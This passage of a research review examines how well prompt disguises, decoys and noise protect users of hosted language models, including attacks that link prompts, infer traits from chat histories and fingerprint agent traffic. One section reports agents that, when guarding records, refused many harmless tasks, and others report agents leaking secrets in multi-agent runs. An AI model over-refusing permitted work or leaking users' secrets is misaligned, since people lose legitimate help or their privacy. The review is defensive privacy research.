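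The formal guarantee is much weaker for a word than for a character. "Lindqvist" has nine letters, so its total ε is 9 × 5.5, or 49.5. That would let the provider's odds change by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, which is no limit in practice. The main evidence for the scheme is therefore the measured restoration rates. Those rates count only exact matches, so if a model restores "Stevenson" as "Stephenson", the name counts as protected. On average, six or seven of the letters in "Lindqvist" would survive, probably enough for a provider with a customer list to find the right name. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that such lists would make guessing easier, but they tested only what a model could recover from a single text.

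The scheme also isn't designed to hide Nora's illness. "Epilepsy" is common enough that the model should be able to repair the word, which it needs to do to answer the question.

Prϵϵmpt adds a gentler kind of noise to numbers such as ages and salaries, because an answer may depend on their approximate size. It uses metric differential privacy, in which the permitted factor grows with the distance between two values:

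Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^(ε × |x − x′|) × Pr[M(x′) = y]

Nearby values are therefore harder to tell apart than distant ones. With an ε of 1, Prϵϵmpt would turn Nora's age of 46 into a number from 43 to 49 about 83% of the time. The provider would still know she is middle-aged. If a prompt contains several such numbers, the software divides ε among them. It can also keep related figures consistent, for example by adding noise to a monthly salary and multiplying the result by 12 to get the annual salary.

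### Decoys beside the real question

TrackMeNot sent its decoy searches in the background, separately from the real ones. *PromptPET* (Yang et al., 2026) instead puts a decoy in the same prompt as the real question. If the user is looking for a therapist, for example, the decoy might be about finding a dentist. The model is told to answer the two questions separately, and software on the user's device then removes the decoy's answer, which it did correctly in 97.6% of cases.

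Yang and colleagues compared decoys with three other ways of treating each sensitive detail, using 2,182 real opening prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chats. GPT-4.1 stood in for a provider that sorts users into advertising categories. The privacy score is higher when the profile drawn from the disguised prompt differs more from the one drawn from the original. The usefulness score compares the answers to the two prompts. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

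| Treatment of each sensitive detail | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Removed | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Made more general | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Replaced with an alternative | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Kept, with a decoy added | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Decoys scored best of the four treatments, but Yang and colleagues' privacy measure favours decoys. The score averages related entries in a profile, so adding "dentist" beside "therapist" lowers the measured exposure even though the provider can still read the request for a therapist. This measure makes sense for an advertising system that records every interest it finds, but it is less informative about a provider that tries to work out which question was real.

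The full PromptPET system chooses a treatment for each detail, and in 84.8% of cases it used decoys. Its overall scores were almost the same as those for decoys alone. The system added a median of 11.6 seconds per prompt. Yang and colleagues tested only single prompts, not attacks that compare several prompts from one account.

Mai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SharedRequest*, mix the prompts of many users. Nora's software would separate the general question, whether someone with a certain illness can drive to work, from the private detail, "epilepsy". It would encrypt the detail so that only the provider could read it, and suggest about ten alternatives. All of this would go to a third party called the noise sampler, which works as follows:

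1. It groups similar questions from different users and uses the suggested alternatives to create decoys.
2. It discards decoys that a classifier finds implausible and adds a random number of copies of the rest, so that the provider can't spot a real question by how often it appears.
3. It shuffles everything and sends it to the provider, which answers every version and scrambles the answers so that the sampler can't read them.
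4. It throws away the answers to the decoys and returns the others to the users, whose devices unscramble them.

The sampler's operator knows who is asking but not which illness they have, while the provider can read the illness but doesn't know who sent the question or whether it is real. As with Oblivious HTTP, this separation works only if the two companies don't share what they know. Mai and colleagues set ε to 1, but under a relaxed guarantee that covers the private details and their plausible alternatives, not the whole prompt.

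The answers were almost as good as those to undisguised prompts. GPT-4o's answers to medical questions scored 8.74 out of 10 with protection and 8.81 without it. To test privacy, Mai and colleagues trained classifiers to separate real prompts from decoys. The classifiers' F1 score was at most 63%, compared with about 80% when the sampler did not filter out implausible decoys. These tests used large batches of prompts but did not follow one user from batch to batch.

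SharedRequest is harder to adopt than the other schemes because the provider has to take part. It also creates a lot of extra work. The legal questions in the test contained 10.7 private details on average, and the sampler produced about 119 decoy combinations for each. Sharing decoys among users reduced this work by a factor of up to 5.6 compared with giving each user a separate set.

### Why useful details are hard to hide

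A model can answer a question only if it receives the information that the answer depends on, and the provider receives the same information. Whether Nora can drive depends on her illness but not her name, so her software can hide her name without making the answer worse, but not her illness. A better answer would also take account of her country, the type of licence she holds and the date of her last seizure, all of which would make her easier to identify.

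Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this conflict is common. They had a local model rate how much each of 7,911 sensitive details mattered to the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 67% scored above 0.6. They then removed equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-importance details and scored the new answers by how many of the original answer's claims survived. That score fell by 0.09 for low-importance details, 0.16 for medium and 0.34 for high.

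Gu and colleagues found the same conflict when they stopped PromptGraph from accounting for the links between phrases. The software then hid more, and the attacker's success at inferring sensitive information fell from 35% to 24%. But Llama's accuracy on the medical questions also fell, from 24.8% to 11.7%.

Hiding only the details that identify a person avoids much of this problem but still reveals a lot about them. WildChat's creators had already removed such details from its prompts, yet Yang and colleagues' profiler found an average of 1.93 interests or personal characteristics per prompt. Decoys reduce the problem because the real detail reaches the model unchanged, but the model has to produce extra answers, and the decoys have to be hard to tell from the real question.

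### What a network observer would still see

None of these six studies tested a disguise against an observer of encrypted traffic, so we can only infer its effect. Like ordinary rewording, a disguise probably hides little from that observer if the answer keeps the same subject and length. For example, changing Nora's name would hardly affect an answer about epilepsy and driving.

Hiding the illness might change the traffic, because the answer would be more general. PromptPET's decoys would probably change it too, since the provider sends both answers and the device removes one only after they arrive. An observer who knew about the scheme could still train a classifier on these combined answers.

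Mai and colleagues planned for an observer who watches the length and timing of answers. In SharedRequest, the provider pads all the answers in a group to the length of the longest and sends them at a constant 20 tokens per second, an approach similar to the fixed sending rate that Carlini and Nasr proposed. This should make answers within a group hard to tell apart.

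## How much protection is left when disguised prompts can be linked?

Nora Lindqvist will probably ask about her epilepsy more than once. She may ask about driving this week, a new medicine next week and travel insurance the week after, from the same account. The privacy tests of prompt disguises described so far used one prompt at a time, so they don't measure what a provider could learn from several of her questions together.

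### How ε adds up

The limit that ε sets covers one noisy release. If the user's device releases the same fact again with new noise, the provider's odds can shift by another factor of up to e^ε. For n releases,

Pr[y₁, …, yₙ | x] ≤ e^(nε) × Pr[y₁, …, yₙ | x′]

Under the basic composition theorem, ten releases about the same fact, each with an ε of 1, guarantee only an ε of 10. Together they could raise the provider's estimate that the fact is true from 1% to as much as 99.6%, while a single release could raise it to at most 2.7%.

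That is a worst-case bound. The provider would reach it only if all ten releases pointed to the right answer as strongly as the guarantee allows. A designer can use the theorem to work out how much protection they can still promise, but finding out how much an observer learns takes a test or a more detailed calculation.

### Why repeating a noisy answer weakens it

Suppose software answers a yes-or-no question about Nora truthfully 75% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. The ε of each report is ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or ln 3, about 1.1. An observer who sees one report and believes it will be right 75% of the time. An observer who sees five independent reports can go with the majority. The last column assumes the observer initially considered yes and no equally likely.

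| Split of the five reports | How often it happens | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 24% | 99.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 41% | 96.4% |
| 3 to 2 | 35% | 75% |

The majority answer among the five reports is right about 90% of the time. The composition theorem limits the change in the odds to a factor of 243, which is reached only when all five reports agree.

The remedy is to add the noise once, store the result and send the stored report every time. The observer's guess is then still right 75% of the time, however many copies the observer collects. The idea comes from *RAPPOR* (2014), which describes a way to collect statistics from people's software and warns that ordinary randomised response gives no lasting protection to someone who reports repeatedly. *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown* (2015) calls the stored report a "permanent randomized response".

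The same reasoning applies to Nora's age. With an ε of 1, Prϵϵmpt's noise would put a single disguised age within a year of the true one about 54% of the time. If the software drew new noise for each of 16 prompts, the average of the 16 disguised ages would be within a year of the true one about 85% of the time.

Reusing a report is easy when software fills in the same field every day. It is harder in free text, where the software must first recognise that "my epilepsy", "my seizures" and "the condition I mentioned" refer to the same fact. Reusing a stand-in can also link queries. If an invented name such as Carla Whitmore appears in ten prompts sent without an account, an observer could guess from the name that they came from one person.

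### Disguised prices over 16 questions

*Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much linking queries weakens disguises for numbers. It studied small firms that repeatedly ask a hosted model about the same confidential prices, unit costs and profit margins. Real firms rarely publish these figures, so the study used invented firms, with typical margins for most sectors based on US tax statistics. Sixty of the firms asked 16 questions each.

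The simulated provider knew how each disguise worked, what prices and margins were typical in each sector, and which figures referred to the same product. Li, Zhao and colleagues counted a margin as recovered if the estimate was within five percentage points, and a unit cost if it was within 10%. The provider would have recovered 20% of the margins and 15% of the unit costs using sector averages alone. The table shows the results when the software chose new random settings for every question.

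| Disguise | Figure recovered | After 1 question | After 16 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all amounts by one random number | Unit cost | 27.8% | 68.9% |
| Multiply each amount by its own random number | Unit cost | 18.9% | 57.2% |
| Replace the numbers but keep their order | Margin | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Prϵϵmpt, ε = 2 | Margin | 18.9% | 51.1% |

The multipliers show most clearly why this happens. They always lie between 0.1 and 10. Suppose that a bakery's cake costs $4 to make, and that the first prompt shows the cost as $0.80. The true cost could then be anything from $0.08 to $8. If the next prompt shows $24, the true cost must be between $2.40 and $240. Only costs from $2.40 to $8 fit both prompts, much as only the real searches fitted together across a user's sets of decoys. In general, after n questions the expected width of the remaining range, measured in logarithms, is

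2 × ln(100) ÷ (n + 1)

After one question, the highest possible cost is 100 times the lowest. After 16, it is typically about 1.7 times the lowest.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that, under the same attack, the order-preserving disguise protected prompts less when it used a new substitution for each one than when it reused a single substitution. The share of margins recovered rose from 23.9% to 53.9% with new substitutions, but only to 24.4% with a reused one. With a more exact attack on the reused substitution, the share rose from 24.4% to 30.0%, but the sample was small enough that the true gain could have been anywhere from nothing to about 14 points.

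Reusing a secret across prompts can't protect information that the first prompt already reveals. In one example, a jacket priced at $104.03 cost $90.01 to buy, and a disguise that multiplies both figures by the same number showed them as $195.47 and $169.13. The multiplication leaves the margin unchanged at 13.5%. New secrets are also harmless when the disguise depends only on the ranking of the numbers, because the provider then learns only the ranking, however many prompts it sees.

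For Prϵϵmpt, the result depended on ε. At ε = 0.5, recovery of margins rose by 8.3 points over 16 questions, but that gain was no longer statistically clear in some follow-up checks. For bakery products, margins hardly leaked at any setting, because the noise was far larger than prices of a few dollars. Li, Zhao and colleagues tested the money functions in Prϵϵmpt's released code, whose protection differs from the guarantee in the original paper. The code chooses the noisy value's range based on the size of the real value. As a result, 99 can appear as 2 but 100 can't, so an observer who sees 2 can rule out 100.

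The gains mostly held when prices drifted by up to 5% between questions and when the provider's estimate of typical prices was somewhat wrong. But the firms were invented, and the provider was told each product's sector and type. The text around the numbers also contained few clues, and having a language model read it as well raised recovery by at most 2.5 points. A real owner's prompts might mention suppliers, rents or competitors, which could help a provider much more.

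### RootGuard adds the noise once

Li, Zhao and colleagues suggested that Prϵϵmpt could store one noisy value for each figure, but did not test this. Two of Prϵϵmpt's designers, Anshumaan and Jha, had already worked on RootGuard, a system built around that idea (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents*). RootGuard is meant for AI agents that pass a user's private figures to outside services, such as a medical agent that sends test results to a diagnostic tool.

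They describe earlier disguises, including Prϵϵmpt, as stateless, meaning the software handles each value separately and keeps no record of what it has released or how the values are related. If it sends a blood glucose reading to two services with separate noise, anyone who sees both has two noisy readings of the same number, and the total ε doubles. If it sends a noisy height and then a separately noised body mass index (BMI), which is calculated from height and weight, the BMI reveals more about the height.

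A calculated value can reveal more than the number it was calculated from. If x lies between 1 and 100, changing it from 1 to 2 covers about 1% of its range, which a little noise can hide. But the same change moves 1/x from 1 to 0.5, about half of its range, so noise of the same relative size won't hide it. For some medical formulas, this effect can make two values more than 100 times as easy to distinguish as the stated ε suggests.

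RootGuard treats the user's original figures as roots. It works in three steps:

1. Before the conversation starts, the software adds noise to each root and stores the result.
2. When a service asks for a root, the software sends the stored value, and it sends the same one if the service asks again.
3. When a service asks for something calculated from the roots, the software works it out from the stored noisy values.

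The service could have done the third step itself, so the answer gives it no new information. The overall ε is therefore fixed at the start, no matter how many questions follow.

Anshumaan and colleagues tested this on eight medical calculations, such as a score for liver scarring, using measurements from a US national health survey. Their attacker asked for the same value repeatedly and calculated the most likely original. The table shows the attacker's average error at ε = 0.1, so higher figures mean better privacy.

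| Requests for the value | New noise each time | RootGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 15.1% |

The attacker received the value once more at the end of each session, when the service needed it for the diagnosis. Averaging 17 noisy readings instead of two should reduce the error to about a third. As expected, when the attacker spread its requests over all the values, the average error under new noise fell from 10.2% to 3.2%. Under RootGuard it stayed at 11.9%.

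After a single request, RootGuard protected the targeted value slightly less than new noise did, because it adds less noise to the figures that matter most to the diagnosis. A simpler version that treated all figures alike kept the attacker's error at 22.4%.

The diagnostic scores were also more accurate with RootGuard. In one comparison at the same total ε, the average error was 7.8% with RootGuard and 20.3% with new noise for each release. RootGuard could use the whole ε on a few roots, while the other method had to divide it among all the releases. But RootGuard added less noise to each root here than in the attack test, so the two results don't show that a single setting gives both this accuracy and that level of protection. The ε values are also on a different scale from those in the composition example. An ε of 0.1 applies to each thousandth of a figure's range, so two values far apart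 are much easier to distinguish than they would be if 0.1 covered the whole range.

Anshumaan and colleagues then ran 21,600 sessions in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, passed on the values, and the accuracy results were similar. They assumed that the software finds every sensitive value without error, and they tested only numbers in single-user sessions. RootGuard would prevent repeated requests from revealing more about Nora's weight, but its stored noise can't hide that she keeps asking about seizures.

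### A chat links itself

In the tests on numbers, the provider had to know that several prompts concerned the same firm or patient. In a chat, the prompts arrive already linked. Panjwani (2026) points out in *CAMP* that common software for building assistants sends the model the full conversation with every new message, so the eighth request also contains the first seven messages.

Panjwani gives the example of a bank customer who mentions their name in the second message, their city in the fourth, their employer in the fifth and their income in the seventh. Together these details may identify one person. Panjwani probably overstates how much ordinary tools would miss, since Presidio scans every message for names and places. But Presidio keeps no record of earlier messages, so it can't detect that an employer and an income reveal more when the customer has already given their city.

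Panjwani's proposed system, CAMP, keeps such a record and gives each conversation a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the history with invented ones. By then the provider has already received the earlier messages unaltered, so the rewriting helps only against someone who sees just the later requests. Panjwani tested CAMP on four invented conversations.

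Other designs replace details from the start. *PAAC* (2026) describes one that always uses the same token for the same value, so that the model can follow the conversation. This also avoids giving the provider several different disguises of one fact. But if "P1" always replaces the same person's name, the provider can link everything the user says about that person. If the messages reveal that P1 drives to work, takes a certain medicine and has a daughter at a named school, the provider has a detailed profile without a name, and one careless message could supply the name.

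### When harmless pieces fit together

No single question revealed that the employee was planning to resign. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this kind of leak with several AI agents that each held part of a company's records. In one example, the first agent can match customer numbers to names, the second holds purchase records, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who asks all three learns that John bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test but has no diagnosed heart condition. This suggests that he may be worried about his heart, which the attacker could not have inferred from any one agent's records.

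Patil and colleagues wrote 119 scenarios, balanced between harmful and harmless combinations. When the agents only reasoned step by step about each request, two of the three models refused just 31% to 39% of the harmful ones. When the agents also tried to work out what the questioner already knew and wanted, the three models refused 89% to 97% of the harmful requests but completed only 53% to 62% of the harmless tasks. The best compromise was to let the agents share their records of past questions and give each one a veto. They then refused 86% to 90% of the harmful requests and completed 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks.

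The attacker in these tests received a correct plan listing which questions to ask, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what a real attacker would achieve. A provider reading a user's prompts doesn't have to ask anything, but it also has no guarantee that the information in them will fit together. The customer number connected the three agents' records, and in a chat the user's account connects the prompts in the same way. A method that disguises each prompt separately has the same limitation as an agent that can't see what the others have revealed.

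One detail can also reveal another. In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that each contained five sensitive statements. They point out that removing a person's daily habits achieves little if the prompt still says that the person is a student, since being a student implies those habits. They built a small model that takes these connections into account when deciding what to keep, remove or replace, and it runs on the user's device. But the model looks at one prompt at a time. If it removes the habits from one prompt and another prompt that week says the user is a student, an observer who links the two could still infer the habits.

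### What remains after users' own statements are gone

Language models can infer personal characteristics that a writer never mentions. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) credits Staab and colleagues with showing in 2024 that models can do this accurately from ordinary online comments. In the 2026 paper's tests, open models inferred characteristics such as age, place and gender with around 50% accuracy. Yan and colleagues reduced this to below 5% by rewriting the revealing words and adding a short string that makes the attacker's model refuse to answer. They designed the method for text posted online. They also argue that rewording alone can't prevent such guesses, especially for characteristics with few possible values.

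Even a single chat can reveal many personal characteristics. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 from one conversation.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied much longer records. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and removed messages in which users directly stated details such as their age, gender or religion. They then tested whether a Llama model could infer three characteristics from the remaining messages.

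| Characteristic | Model's F1 score | F1 score from always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The score for country is weak evidence about disguises, because most Brazilians can be recognised by their use of Portuguese. Place names may also have stayed in the text. Zaman and Garimella describe removing names and places, but according to their detailed method, they used the detection software only for a separate count of what users disclose, and the filter for personal statements did not cover location.

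The model relied heavily on stereotypes to infer gender and age. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, and misclassified almost half of the women this way. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An observer who draws the wrong conclusion can still harm the user, for example by using it to choose which job adverts they see.

Zaman and Garimella also measured how much of a user's history the model needed before it settled on the right answer. For gender and country, the median was 5%, the smallest portion they tried, and for age it was 70%. The histories averaged roughly 1,000 messages, so 5% could be about 50 messages for a typical heavy user. How much a long session adds therefore depends on which fact is being inferred. The model usually recognised a user's language or main interests early on, but it needed many more messages to estimate age.

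### Evidence that most leaks come early

Some research suggests that long conversations add less privacy loss than people might fear from the composition theorem. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) studied teams of AI agents in 485 workplace scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. They ran each scenario once with each of two versions of a secret, for a total of 970 runs of up to 20 turns. In 311 of the runs, the secret appeared in the agents' messages, logs or other output.

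| Turns | Runs in which the secret first appeared | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 19 |
| 2–3 | 188 | 94 |
| 4–5 | 16 | 8 |
| 6–10 | 19 | 4 |
| 11–20 | 69 | 7 |

About 60% of the first disclosures came in the second or third turn. Agents running out of secrets does not fully explain this, since 763 runs still had theirs after turn 3. Ogundoyin and Ikram found no sustained build-up. In 179,098 checks, some of which combined the views of two agents, they also confirmed no case in which a secret could be reconstructed from material that did not contain it. *Loose Lips* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six-turn conversations between agents, where the leakage rate peaked in the first one or two turns for almost every model.

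These results are good evidence about when an agent reveals a secret, but a person's chats with a provider differ in several ways. Ogundoyin and Ikram tracked one secret per run, so they couldn't see a profile forming from several facts. They also scripted which kind of turn came next. Agents revealed the secret in 26% of turns where they were asked to confirm something, but in no more than 3% of any other kind, so the timing may partly reflect the script. None of the reconstruction checks linked separate sessions, and the scenarios, unlike those of Patil and colleagues, weren't written so that the pieces would fit together.

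People also seem to spread their disclosures almost evenly over time. In the ChatGPT histories, 34.5% of all messages contained personal information, and on average the first half of a user's history held 52.2% of these messages. If a disguise adds new noise each time, a provider can still learn from later mentions of a fact that was first disclosed early.

### The missing test on real conversations

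In their September 2026 work on disguising prompts, Liu and colleagues left multi-turn conversations to future research. They drew many of their prompts from public collections of real chats, but disguised each prompt separately.

None of these studies disguised the prompts in real people's conversations and then measured what a provider could infer from the whole series. Li, Zhao and colleagues linked disguised prompts, but the prompts came from invented firms. Anshumaan and colleagues used real patients' measurements in artificial sessions. Zaman and Garimella used real chat histories and a realistic observer, but they deleted messages instead of disguising them. Their participants had also chatted without any protection, and people who trust a disguise might tell a chatbot more.

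## What can be learned by watching a user's AI traffic across many tasks?

A network observer can't read prompts, so it has to build a profile from traffic alone. AI agents make this easier than chats do. An agent may visit dozens of websites, call outside tools and query a model many times to finish one task, producing traffic at each step. Most research on combining observations therefore concerns agents.

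### Research agents that browse from the user's own machine

A research agent answers a question by searching the web, reading what it finds and writing a report. Some people run one on their own computer to keep sensitive questions away from an AI company. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) showed that this exposes the user to a different observer, one watching the network. The agents tested visited roughly 70 to 140 domains per question, and an observer can get a good idea of the question from the domain names alone. For a question about silicone roof coatings, the domains included a coatings manufacturer, a directory of local roofers and an architecture website.

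The attack works only if the observer can see those names. Jeong and colleagues assumed that the user's DNS lookups were unencrypted, that TLS connections revealed the server's name, and that the user was not using a VPN or Tor. They did not test the attack using IP addresses alone.

A hosted agent browses from the AI company's servers, so the user's internet provider would see only the connection to that company, not these domains. But the AI company would see both the prompt and the browsing. Running the agent locally doesn't always keep the prompt from an AI company either. GPT Researcher, the agent in the main tests, ran locally but called OpenAI's models.

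### How much of a prompt the domains revealed

Jeong and colleagues gave a language model five lists of domains, each with the prompt that had produced it, and asked it to write the prompt behind a new list. The prompts came from three public collections used in search research, with 20 test prompts from each.

GPT-4 broke the original and reconstructed prompts into a goal, a type of source and a subject, then rated how well they matched on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the average ratings for the 20 prompts in the main test.

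| What GPT-4 compared | Rating |
|---|---|
| Goal, such as comparing or planning | 0.770 |
| Type of source or service | 0.735 |
| Subject | 0.520 |
| Level of detail | 0.640 |

Jeong and colleagues report in the abstract that the attack recovered over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts, which seems to refer to the first two rows. This is not the share of prompts recovered. They also told GPT-4 to be generous with partial matches. They would count "How do work visas differ across southern Europe?" as a successful reconstruction of a request to compare digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain. A separate rating of whether the original and reconstructed prompts set the same task averaged only 0.415.

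The main test also used the agent's own log of the sites it had visited, which has less noise than network traffic. Another agent, AutoGen, recorded adverts and trackers too, as a real observer would. With AutoGen, the ratings on the same prompts were 0.565 for the goal and 0.625 for the type of source. AutoGen also browses differently, so the extra noise may not explain the whole difference from the main test.

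Adding the times of the visits brought no consistent improvement. The information is in the names, so padding or delaying messages would do little against this attack. Replacing OpenAI's models with downloadable ones didn't help much either; the ratings were 0.735 for the goal and 0.745 for the type of source.

### What a week of questions added

Jeong and colleagues tested whether an observer could learn about the user as well as the question. They took invented people from a public collection that describes each person by 32 traits, such as age, religion, job and personality. GPT-4o wrote seven sessions of three to five prompts for each person, to represent a week of use. AutoGen carried out the prompts, and a language model inferred the traits from all the domains together. The observer had to know that the sessions came from the same user, for example from the IP address.

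The final test covered 35 people. After three sessions, the attack accurately inferred 6 to 10 traits for most of them. After seven sessions, it typically inferred 12 to 14, and at most 19. This is direct evidence that linked sessions reveal more than separate ones, but a guess counted as accurate if its similarity score was above 0.7, which is a fairly loose standard. A guess that was off by eight years on age or $50,000 on income would pass.

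The prompts also made the task easier, because Jeong and colleagues chose five traits for each person and told GPT-4o to reveal every one of them at some point in the week. Other traits often scored above 0.5, but generally lower than the chosen ones.

Some of the highest scores may have little to do with the traffic. A model could do well on health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90) by always giving the common answer, since most American adults have insurance and have never served in the military. The change between three and seven sessions is more informative because that strategy would score the same on both. Average scores rose from 0.39 to 0.45 for demographic traits, from 0.68 to 0.73 for occupational ones and from 0.48 to 0.56 for psychological ones.

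### Decoy prompts for a research agent

Jeong and colleagues then tested a defence modelled on TrackMeNot. Of the published tests described here, theirs comes closest to showing whether decoys for each query protect a user across a session.

For every real prompt, a language model writes decoys on the same broad subject but with a different aim or detail. If the user asks how to recognise depression in a friend and find help, a decoy might be a request to compare yoga and meditation for better sleep. The agent researches all the prompts at once, so the observer sees one combined list of domains, and the user gets only the report on the real prompt.

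The lists were combined in two ways. The first kept the real domains in order but scattered them among the decoys' domains. The second, meant to represent a stronger defence, put all the domains in random order. The last column of the table averages the percentage falls in six scores: GPT-4's four ratings, the rating for setting the same task, and a measure of the two texts' similarity.

| Decoys | Order of domains | Goal | Type of source | Subject | Average fall in six scores |
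|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 | – |
| 1 | Real order kept | 0.610 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 24% |
| 3 | Real order kept | 0.645 | 0.615 | 0.420 | 23% |
| 5 | Real order kept | 0.565 | 0.590 | 0.395 | 29% |
| 1 | Random | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.510 | 9% |
| 3 | Random | 0.685 | 0.645 | 0.455 | 17% |
| 5 | Random | 0.650 | 0.695 | 0.465 | 18% |

Jeong and colleagues report in their abstract that the defences reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average. They don't show the calculation, but 29% matches the result for five decoys with the real order kept, which is the largest reduction in the table. The average over all six settings is 20%.

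Most of the protection came from the first decoy. When the real order was kept, going from one decoy to five increased the average fall by only five percentage points, although five decoys mean about six times as much browsing as none. Random order gave less protection for every number of decoys tested, and Jeong and colleagues don't explain why. With only 20 prompts, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

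The decoys also leave the broad subject visible. If Nora Lindqvist's agent pairs each of her questions about epilepsy with a decoy about a different illness, epilepsy will be the only illness that keeps recurring. Decoy web searches have the same problem.

For the week-long test, Jeong and colleagues used a version designed to avoid this. The software keeps a rough estimate of the user's traits and writes decoy prompts as if from an invented person who differs from the user, for example in religion or politics. It pairs each real prompt with one of these decoys, so the decoys form a misleading pattern of their own.

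| Type of trait | Median score without decoys | Median score with decoys | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 0.444 | 0.408 | −8.1% |
| Occupational | 0.898 | 0.679 | −24.3% |
| Psychological | 0.525 | 0.503 | −4.2% |
| Behavioural | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.0% |

Only the occupational traits became much harder to infer. The average reduction was about 9%, compared with 24% when one decoy protected a single prompt and the real order was kept. This fits the expectation that decoys work less well across a session, but the two tests used different agents and scores, so repetition may not be the reason. Jeong and colleagues did not report a comparison of the decoys after three and seven sessions, which would have been more useful.

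The observer in these tests was also fairly weak. Jeong and colleagues ran their original attack on the combined traffic and don't describe any attempt to remove the decoys first. An observer who first trained on sample decoys, as Peddinti and Saxena did with TrackMeNot, might do better.

### Visiting fewer websites

Sending less traffic may protect the user about as well as sending more. Jeong and colleagues measured how removing some of the domains affected the attack and the quality of the agent's report. A language model rated how useful each report would be to the reader.

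| Share of domains | Goal | Type of source | Usefulness of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.735 | 8.55 |
| 40% | 0.765 | 0.700 | 8.50 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.555 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.455 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.410 | 7.65 |

Keeping only 10% of the domains left the report about as useful as before and lowered the goal rating to 0.610, the same rating as when one decoy was added and the real order was kept. Jeong and colleagues suggest that agents should rely more on general sites such as Wikipedia, which people visit for many reasons, or on what the model already knows.

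This helps less when the task needs a revealing site, such as a clinic's. The table also shows that an observer can learn from very few domains. At 2%, an agent that visits 70 domains would have only one or two left, yet the ratings were still well above zero, partly because the scoring was generous.

### Recognising which hosted agent someone uses

When the agent runs on a company's servers, the user's internet provider must again rely on the size and timing of encrypted messages. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used an attack they called AgentPrint to test what message size and timing reveal about GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people customise with their own instructions, files and tools.

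Different tools produce different traffic. An agent that draws pictures might send a short description, pause while it creates the image and then transfer a large file. One that searches for scientific papers might make a quick call to an outside service and then stream a long summary. AgentPrint counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction over short intervals and uses a neural network to recognise the pattern.

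Zhang, Deng and colleagues wrote 150 prompts for each of 50 of the most popular GPTs. They recorded 7,311 interactions with these GPTs and 428 interactions with 166 other GPTs. Their method, AgentPrint, identified which GPT was in use with an F1 score of 0.866 when the user could choose only from the original 50. The score fell to 0.848 when the test included the others. These scores used all the browser's traffic during the interaction, including traffic from other websites. With traffic to ChatGPT alone, the scores were 0.824 and 0.812.

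The choice of agents made them easier to tell apart. Zhang, Deng and colleagues left out GPTs that had no special tools, and they wrote prompts to make each remaining agent use its main function. They also discarded short answers that contained only text. Agents that mostly produced text were more likely to be confused with one another, so the results probably don't apply to someone who uses ordinary ChatGPT for everything.

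These results are still a reason for caution about padding. NetEcho (Zhang, Wu and colleagues) classed the chatbot on OpenAI's own website as fully protected because it sent large, padded packets, but AgentPrint recognised agents on that website. The two teams may have recorded different versions of the service, but padding that hides the words of an answer may not hide a long pause followed by an image.

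Disguising the prompt wouldn't hide the choice of agent either, and that choice can itself be sensitive. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had a language model judge what using each of 12,432 GPTs would reveal about a person. It judged that 3,184 directly revealed something about the user's occupation, 159 about religion and 110 about health. Nobody checked these judgments against real users, but someone who opens an agent for breast cancer patients reveals a lot before typing anything.

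### From a list of agents to an occupation

Zhang, Deng and colleagues then asked whether the agents a user chooses over time would reveal the user's type of work. They compared the tasks each agent can help with to the tasks in a US government database of 923 occupations, which they sorted into 11 groups. They gave the most weight to the agents each user used most.

To simulate users, one language model described a working day in each occupation, and another picked the five agents that would help most. The attack then listed three likely groups for each user. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models could help with much of the work, the list included the right group 73.9% of the time. Across all 923 occupations, it did so 58.9% of the time.

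The test with real people used survey answers, not captured traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues asked 49 people to look through 55 agents, choose those they would probably use at work and rank their top five. The researchers then added random errors to represent the mistakes AgentPrint would make in recognising agents. The right group was among the three guesses 69.1% of the time.

Some groups were much larger than others, so an observer with no information about a user could also guess well. The last column shows how often that observer would be right by always guessing the three largest groups.

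| Users | First guess right | Right group among three guesses | Always naming the three largest groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users | 41.2% | 73.9% | 51.7% |
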